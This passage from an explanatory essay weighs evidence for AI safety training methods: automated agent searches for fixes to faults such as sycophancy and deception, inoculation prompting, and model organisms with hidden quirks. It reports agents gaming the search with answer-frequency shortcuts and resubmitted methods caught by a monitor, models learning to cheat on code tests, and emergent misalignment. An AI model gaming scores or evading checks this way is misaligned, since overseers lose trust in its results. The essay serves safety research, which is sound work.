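A simplified example shows why this could fail. Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time and prefers reply B, while the strong model gives reply A a 90% chance of being better. The odds in favour of A are (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 3.9 to 1, so the method overrules the teacher. If the strong model gives A only a 55% chance, the odds are (0.55 ÷ 0.45) × (0.3 ÷ 0.7), or about 0.5 to 1, so the method keeps the teacher's label. When the strong model's preferences are slight, the method rarely overrules the teacher and therefore adds little.

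Wen and colleagues report that this is roughly what happened. Sonnet 4's base model had preferences too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect their own set-up was at fault, because it made the model choose A or B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced clearer preferences. If so, the trial failed because of how they questioned the model, and the method could still work on Sonnet 4.

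The method improves training by correcting labels, so a developer can measure the strong model's preferences in the target setting before a full training run. This kind of check is part of comparative process tracing. Weak preferences would be a good reason to stop and try another way of asking the model, but strong preferences would not guarantee success, because the model could be confidently wrong.

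### What a reason written in advance can establish

In the later study, the agents had to write a short paper for each method, explaining why the fault arises and how the method should correct it. The software locked the paper before training began. A monitor compared the paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. Wen and colleagues do not report locked explanations for the earlier search.

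An explanation locked before the result was known can't have been invented to fit it, as the alteplase explanation for nerinetide may have been. But people can still choose among explanations afterwards. With about 150 methods for a fault, each with its own explanation, the winning method's explanation would get the most attention even if the explanations had nothing to do with the scores. Most of the explanations also predict only that the score will rise, and a method can raise the score for some other reason.

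Much about the winning method for deception remains untested. The agent trained the model on pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement, such as the correct capital of a country, and the other a false one. The model learned to continue from the true statement and to correct the false one. The agent argued that since only the truth of the statement differed, the model would have to respond to that and not just contradict whatever it read.

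The method closed 82% of the gap, but this doesn't show that the agent's argument is right. The statements came from short lists of capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents, so the model might have learned only to correct mistakes about such familiar facts. The good held-out result counts against this narrow explanation. A more direct test would be to retrain the model without the true statements. If the agent is right, the new model should "correct" statements that are true.

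Part of the reasoning behind this method has better evidence. One of the human researchers proposed a similar method for the same model, and cited an experiment in which other researchers copied the model's internal activity from a neutral prompt into its processing of a prompt that put it under pressure. The model resisted the pressure 86% of the time instead of 49%. Those researchers changed a proposed internal cause and observed the effect, which provides evidence that a written argument can't. The result supports the idea that the model can still produce the right answer under pressure, but not the agent's claim about how pairs of true and false statements change the model.

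If that idea is right, such methods should help only when the model answers honestly without pressure, because they train it to give the same answer under pressure. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* found that training of this general kind can strengthen a fault that a model already has. Knowing this, a developer can check whether a new model answers honestly without pressure before using the method on it.

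Chen and colleagues also tested which broad ingredients mattered for sycophancy by rerunning the search with restrictions on the methods. When the agents could only train the model to imitate example answers, their best method closed 4.5% of the gap, even though they could construct the examples however they liked. The researchers then also allowed self-distillation, which trains the model to match the probabilities that a version of itself gives each possible next word. The best result rose to 18.7%, compared with 26.4% in the unrestricted search.

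This is evidence that the form of training matters more than the choice of examples, at least for this fault. It doesn't identify a mechanism, because it doesn't show what changes inside the model. The researchers ran each restricted search only once. They also didn't test the resulting methods on the held-out benchmark, so the comparison can't show whether self-distillation also improves transfer.

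### How far the results support transfer

Luck is unlikely to explain the ten held-out results. If the methods had no effect on the held-out benchmarks, and each was as likely to score above the original model as below it, all ten would score above it about once in 1,000 times. The tests also varied in subject and format, which makes a shared error less likely than if the researchers had repeated one benchmark ten times.

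Variety doesn't remove the danger. In the earlier search, some agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so they could label solutions without using the weak teacher. Such shortcuts also worked on the harder problems the researchers had set aside to test generalisation, because those problems had the same weakness. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries. They had to find out how the methods worked, because the shortcuts looked like successes on test scores alone.

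Choosing the best of about 150 methods also exaggerates the main scores. Suppose all 150 were equally good and chance gave their scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The highest score would be about 2.6 standard deviations, or more than 10 points, above the true value. That could account for a good part of a 26% result but very little of a 96% one. This exaggeration doesn't affect the finding that the top-scoring method for each fault beat the original model on the held-out benchmark, because the researchers didn't use that benchmark to choose the method.

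A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. The researchers did not include any of the 39 among the methods they reported.

The audits suggest the last part of the search added little. On deception, the original model scored 7.5 in the audit, a mid-ranked method lowered the score to 5.4, and the winner lowered it only to 5.7. On prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-ranked method and to 2.1 with the winner. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each fault, so they may have missed a small improvement near the top. Still, many of the methods seem to share whatever carries over to conversations.

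The search also had a cost that its safety scores do not include. The researchers rejected a method if it clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. They defined a clear reduction as one where the 95% confidence intervals before and after training did not overlap. On a test with 200 questions and an accuracy near 75%, each interval extends

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.06

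or about 6 points in each direction, so the model could lose almost 12 points and still pass. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points. A standard test of the difference between two such results would detect a fall of about 8.5 points.

The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score on all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each drop was small enough to pass the check, but ten drops out of ten are unlikely to be due to chance, even given that some runs started from the same model. The researchers acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a substantial loss. They also did not measure other abilities, such as writing code, so a developer who relied on these methods would have to test those for damage too.

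The evidence about scale comes from only two model sizes, which is too few to show whether the benefit shrinks with model size, as it did for some optimisers. The original models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion.

The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last after further training. Developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing working code. If telling users what they want to hear earns a higher reward, this training could bring sycophancy back. This would be a form of masking, which testing the safety method by itself can't reveal.

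### Searching directly on larger models

Developers can avoid the problem of scale by running the search on the model they want to improve. In one trial, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. This version had received some safety training but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models. The agent could create training examples but not invent new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap using about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

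These figures come from the Petri audit on which the agent was trying to improve scores, so the comparison probably favours the agent's solution. The researchers had no separate test for comparing the two models. The trial also did not test transfer, because the agent developed the solution on the same model that the researchers scored. The trial does show that such a search can be practical on a large commercial model, so developers may not need to rely on results from small ones.

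Two week-long searches on public models with 32 and 72 billion parameters also improved results on all ten safety measures they used. In the smaller model, the best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the search would have chosen this higher-scoring method, which gained much of its score from refusals.

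### Errors that nobody detects

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated safety research could lead people to believe that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if the agents doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They focus on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

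Judging whether a very capable system is safe involves at least two such tasks. Researchers can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so they rely on substitutes such as honesty tests and must decide how much these reveal. They also have to combine many pieces of evidence that may share a mistake.

A flaw shared by all the tests can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe system passes every test, and an unsafe one has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, an unsafe system has a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten in a row, so ten passes raise the probability of safety to 99.9%. But if there is a 10% chance that all the tests share a flaw that lets an unsafe system pass, it passes all ten about 10% of the time, and ten passes raise the probability of safety to only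 about 91%. As with the stroke drugs, a hundred more tests with the same possible flaw would add little evidence.

Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors to be harder to find in research by AI than in research by people. Training agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of will tend to leave the mistakes those reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. Agents can produce more research than people can check, and some of their arguments may eventually be too difficult for people to follow. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but a mistake in AI safety research might be discovered only after someone has released a dangerous system.

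Chen and colleagues cite this argument and reply that they used benchmarks chosen in advance to determine whether a method works. This answers part of the argument well, because a separate program tests the trained model, so an agent can't raise its score by writing a persuasive paper. The researchers could also use the held-out benchmarks to catch methods that worked only on the tests the agents were optimising for.

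The design still depends on human judgement about what the benchmarks measure. People chose the ten faults, decided which tests involved the same mechanism, and read about 25 questions and 25 responses from each benchmark before accepting it. If a benchmark measures deception poorly, the search will find methods that improve the score but may not reduce deception. Chen and colleagues also point out that there is no benchmark for a fault nobody has noticed.

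Claude models proposed the methods, checked the code, conducted the audits and judged them, so the same blind spot could affect each of these stages. Benchmarks from outside groups, some of which use fixed scoring rules, partly protect against this, and an audit by a model from another developer would offer more protection.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest two ways to make progress when nobody can measure success directly. People could break a difficult judgement into parts they can check, or researchers could learn enough about how training generalises to predict its effects in settings they can't test. The second approach would require much stronger evidence of mechanism than the reasons the agents wrote down. For sycophancy or jailbreaks in an existing model, a developer can usually run a test instead of relying on a prediction, but they can't test whether a more capable system would cause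 serious harm if it had the chance.

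## Inoculation prompting: a safety method with a partial explanation

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a language model on flawed examples without teaching it the flaw. During training, the developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. When people later use the model without that instruction, it tends to misbehave less than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. Agents in the automated search chose methods by their scores, but the researchers who developed inoculation prompting also proposed an explanation for it, and they and others have tested its predictions.

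### An example

Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems whose solutions cheat. Each problem comes with one test, and the solution just returns the answer that this test expects. If the task is to double a number and the test is that 4 gives 8, the cheating solution returns 8 for every input. The developer uses two versions of the prompt:

- In training: "Write a function that doubles a number. The code only has to work for this example: 4 gives 8."
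- In use: "Write a function that doubles a number. Example: 4 gives 8."

The training answer is the cheating solution, but it now does what the prompt asked. With the second prompt, the model should write code that really doubles numbers.

### The first experiments

Two groups developed the method independently in 2025. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, started with harmless traits, training Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. With an ordinary training prompt, the model learned both traits. When the training prompt told it to respond in Spanish, the trained model gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English if the test prompt asked it to be concise, but only 35% with a plainer test prompt. When the training prompt asked for capitals, at least 96% of the answers were in Spanish without capitals with either test prompt.

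The group then turned to emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code, on cheating at tasks, and on odd tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour in all three cases. When prompted without that instruction, the models still showed the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

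Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested the method on four kinds of flawed data, using smaller models:

| Model | Flaw in the training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B base | Code works only on the visible test | With two of four prompts, the model solved more problems than before training |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Restaurant reviews that mention ambiance always have high ratings | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost by relying on this pattern |
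| Gemma 2B Instruct | The user's answer to a maths problem is always right | Most prompts saying the user was right reduced sycophancy, but prompts asking for praise mostly did not |
| Qwen 2 7B base | Persuasive Reddit replies are also toxic | Four of five prompts reduced toxicity more than a safety instruction added only at test time |

A later replication, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, measured the effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3%.

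### From copied answers to reinforcement learning

In those experiments, the models learned by imitating existing answers. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own answers, so it can discover ways to cheat that nobody showed it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation prompting at Anthropic on models that learned to cheat in this way. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used the method to train its frontier models.

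The prompts that worked also differed between reinforcement learning and imitation training. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while Wichers and colleagues, who used imitation training, got the best results by describing the particular form of cheating. This may be because imitation training fixes the answers in advance, so the prompt has to make those answers likely. In reinforcement learning the model writes its answers after reading the prompt, so general permission to cheat may be enough to explain any cheating that follows.

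The method therefore worked even though both the source of the answers and the kind of prompt had changed. This is better evidence of transfer than another success with imitation would be. But a developer would have needed to know beforehand how the model would cheat in order to use the highly specific prompts in reinforcement learning.

### Why asking for a fault might prevent it

Training changes a model more when the model assigns a low probability to the training answer. Suppose a model cheats 1% of the time before training, and the training data push this rate towards 90%. To reach 90%, training has to make cheating 90 times as likely. If an instruction to cheat raises the starting rate to 50%, training under that instruction only has to make cheating 1.8 times as likely.

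*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses this idea with logarithms. The pressure left after adding the instruction is the original pressure minus the part that the instruction accounts for:

log(90 ÷ 1) − log(50 ÷ 1) = log(90 ÷ 50)

or about 4.5 − 3.9 = 0.6. The model has less reason to become a general cheat, because the instruction already explains most of the cheating.

Wichers and colleagues turned the explanation into a formula for how the model behaves when the instruction is absent:

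change without the instruction = k × (level the data reward − level the instruction already produces)

Here k is the share of the change learned under the instruction that carries over to ordinary use. Suppose the model normally cheats on 10% of problems and the data reward cheating on 90%. If an instruction raises cheating to 80% before training, 10 points remain to be learned. If k is 1, cheating in ordinary use then rises from 10% to 20%. A weaker instruction that raises cheating to 30% leaves 60 points to be learned, so cheating in ordinary use rises to 70%, compared with 90% with no instruction.

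It follows that instructions should work better the more strongly they bring out the fault before training, and that irrelevant instructions should do nothing unless k is below 1. The method should fail if the model ignores the instruction, and it should block a useful trait if the instruction brings out that trait along with the fault. The fault should return when somebody gives the instruction again, because training never taught the model to disobey it.

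### Which predictions held

Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the fault before training, then compared this with how well the instruction worked. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but did not mention the fault failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

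They also ran a more direct test by changing what an instruction meant to the model. They first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers with the Alice instruction, and it still spoke Spanish as Bob. When the researchers skipped the first stage, the Alice instruction gave no protection, and the model spoke German as Bob too. Like the mutation that made cells resistant to OTS964, this test changed a proposed cause and altered the effect. In a similar experiment with capital letters, however, the Alice instruction worked only weakly.

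The prediction about useful traits also held in one test. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on answers that were playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training prevented the model from becoming brief but left it almost as playful as ordinary training would have. When the training answers were playful and empathetic instead, asking for playfulness prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already brought out some of the empathy.

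The explanation doesn't easily account for the fact that several instructions worked even though none made the untrained Qwen 2 base model cheat. An instruction may have raised the chance of a cheating answer from, for example, one in a million to one in a thousand. That would greatly reduce the training pressure on the model to change, but cheating would still rarely show up in a sample of answers. Researchers could check this by measuring the probabilities directly.

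Another awkward result comes from training GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. This training raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from 10% to 25%. Tan and colleagues could prevent the increase with an instruction to love owls, but an instruction to hate owls also worked, and one to love birds did not. The model may have learned to produce the word "owl" more readily without learning anything like a preference.

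Small changes in wording can matter too. With the sycophancy data, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". The explanation gives developers a good way to discard weak instructions, but not a reliable way to pick the best one.

*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to bring out harmful advice or emergent misalignment before training, possibly because the models refused harmful requests. A model with better safety training could therefore be harder to inoculate, although a developer can easily check for this by trying the instruction before training starts.

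### Is the behaviour only tied to the prompt?

A rival explanation is that the model learns to do whatever the data show, but only when it sees the wording used in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. In the formula, it means k is small. If k were 0.25, a model trained with an irrelevant instruction could learn the full 80 points of cheating, but only 20 would carry over to ordinary use, along with only a quarter of any useful skill.

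They tested the idea by repeating experiments from both 2025 papers. In some setups, a fixed but irrelevant sentence in the training prompts reduced the unwanted trait, which the original explanation doesn't predict. For example, one such sentence significantly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code. Inoculation instructions also often suppressed the trait the researchers wanted to keep.

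Varying the instruction's wording should weaken the tie to any one phrasing. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of rephrased instructions, the useful traits often returned, but in most set-ups the unwanted ones also increased. In the insecure-code experiment, rephrasing removed the protection altogether. Their evidence is uneven, because irrelevant sentences made the Spanish and capitals habits spread more widely, and each result came from a single training run. They conclude that the tie to wording explains part of the published effect, but they can't say how much.

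Other results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Wichers and colleagues estimated k for 32 combinations of training data, instruction and trait in GPT-4.1 mini, and it was usually close to 1. In the 6.9-billion-parameter models, instructions that asked for the fault worked better than placebo instructions. Some of the protection also remained when the researchers put the inoculation instruction back. If the model had only tied the fault to that instruction, the fault should have returned in full.

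In the discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project gives a third account. The original theory was that the instruction kept the model obedient by making the training answers what the user had asked for. The project member now thinks the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating "persona". This is close to the formula, under which the model should cheat less after training if the instruction makes it cheat more than the data reward. Under the original theory, the instruction should describe the training answers accurately, whereas under the new one it should ask for something worse.

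### Faults that return

The unwanted behavior often returns when prompts resemble those used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code, obvious lies and answers in the persona of Hitler. Inoculation removed misalignment on the usual test questions, but the misalignment returned when prompts included the inoculation instruction, harmless instructions of a similar form, or even some instructions that meant the opposite.

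The original explanation predicts that the instruction will bring the fault back, but not that the opposite instruction will too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) may help explain why it does. In Qwen2.5 models of two sizes, prompts brought back more of the fault when they produced internal activity similar to that of the training prompts. This similarity predicted the fault's return better than similarity in words or meaning did. The study didn't alter the internal activity to see whether the fault changed, so the activity may only accompany the cause.

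The problem also occurs without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary prompts, but 22.3% of the time when told to format its answers as Python code. With inoculation, misalignment under such prompts was lower if the model had written the training answers itself or if the answers included reasoning, though neither eliminated it. Both are probably features of Anthropic's reinforcement learning, so the problem may be smaller there.

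Researchers have tried to make the trigger harder to activate. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training instructions. Putting that word in a test prompt raised the misalignment rate from 0.21 to 0.51 on questions like those in training. Telling the model that it was not in the situation the word named often raised the rate too. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) instead trained a special label to stand for the fault. This removed the trigger for cheating on code in two of three models but failed on the sycophancy and toxicity tasks.

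A developer can also add the instruction only where the fault is likely to appear. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tested what happens when some flawed answers are missed and keep their ordinary prompts. These answers made the fault more common in ordinary use, and the effect grew as more were missed. This fits the original explanation, since nothing in an ordinary prompt accounts for the flaw.

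Preventing a fault such as sycophancy may not be enough. In *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, models trained with inoculation prompting on maths problems rarely corrected a user's mistake. A model can stop agreeing with a wrong answer without learning to give the right one. Inoculation can reduce the pressure to learn a fault, but it supplies no examples of the behaviour that should replace it.

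Developers can use these results to make two checks. Before training, they can easily measure how strongly an instruction brings out the fault. After training, their tests should include prompts that resemble the training instructions, because a customer might innocently write something similar, such as that only the visible tests matter.

### Whether evidence from a faulty model transfers

Most of these studies used model organisms, and findings about their internals may not apply to a model that developed a similar fault during ordinary training.

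Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. Using seven methods, they trained 61 models from two small base models, giving each one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. Some methods trained a model to imitate examples or to learn from documents about the quirk, and others trained it to prefer one of two answers. In the most realistic method, they worked the quirk into the data for one stage of the base model's original training.

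For each quirk, the researchers adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. They then applied four tools for reading the models' internal activity, including an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, and the logit lens, which translates that activity into words.

The tools' success varied widely, even between models that behaved alike. On average, the activation oracle identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the 61 models, but only 10.8% of the time in those trained by the realistic method. The researchers also trained models to imitate the outputs of the first group, using a different base model for each imitator. The oracle succeeded 16.3% of the time in these imitators, and 5.6% of the time when the original model had learned from pairs of answers.

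No simple correction would account for this variation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data, which is supposed to make a quirk harder to find, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk and the base model. Yet repeating the cake experiment with the training data in a different order gave nearly the same results. A laboratory that checked its findings only by repeating one training method could therefore become confident in a result that would not hold under another.

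Wang and colleagues had already linked damage in model organisms to the performance of such tools. When they reanalysed 19 of these models, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So damage may make a quirk harder to find, but Szablewski and colleagues found that unrealistic training often makes it easier to find. Without knowing which effect is larger, an investigator can't say whether a tool's score on a model organism is higher or lower than it would be on a natural fault.

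Wang and colleagues propose judging a model organism by whether it keeps its general abilities and natural-looking outputs, as well as by whether it shows the fault. To reduce the damage, they average the parameters of the faulty model with those of the original:

new parameters = (1 − q) × original + q × faulty

The model keeps the whole fault and all the damage when q is 1, and loses both when q is 0. The experiments applied this averaging to models with biases in medical reasoning, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis when the patient is a woman. The averaged models kept more of their abilities and wrote more naturally. An AI agent's success at finding the biases again varied with these measures of quality.

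But a model that resembles its healthy original doesn't necessarily resemble a model with a natural fault. To check directly, researchers would need to know what the natural fault looks like inside the model, which is the extrapolator's circle again. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models made in many different ways, a form of robustness analysis. Their own models had only about a billion parameters and harmless quirks, so a tool that passed such a test would still need testing on larger models with real faults.

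The same caution applies to the internal similarity that predicts when an inoculated fault returns. Researchers found it in Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned to show two faults. Models that learn to cheat during reinforcement learning would be a better next test, because nobody supplies the cheating answers. Researchers could also alter the internal activity in those models and see whether the cheating returns.
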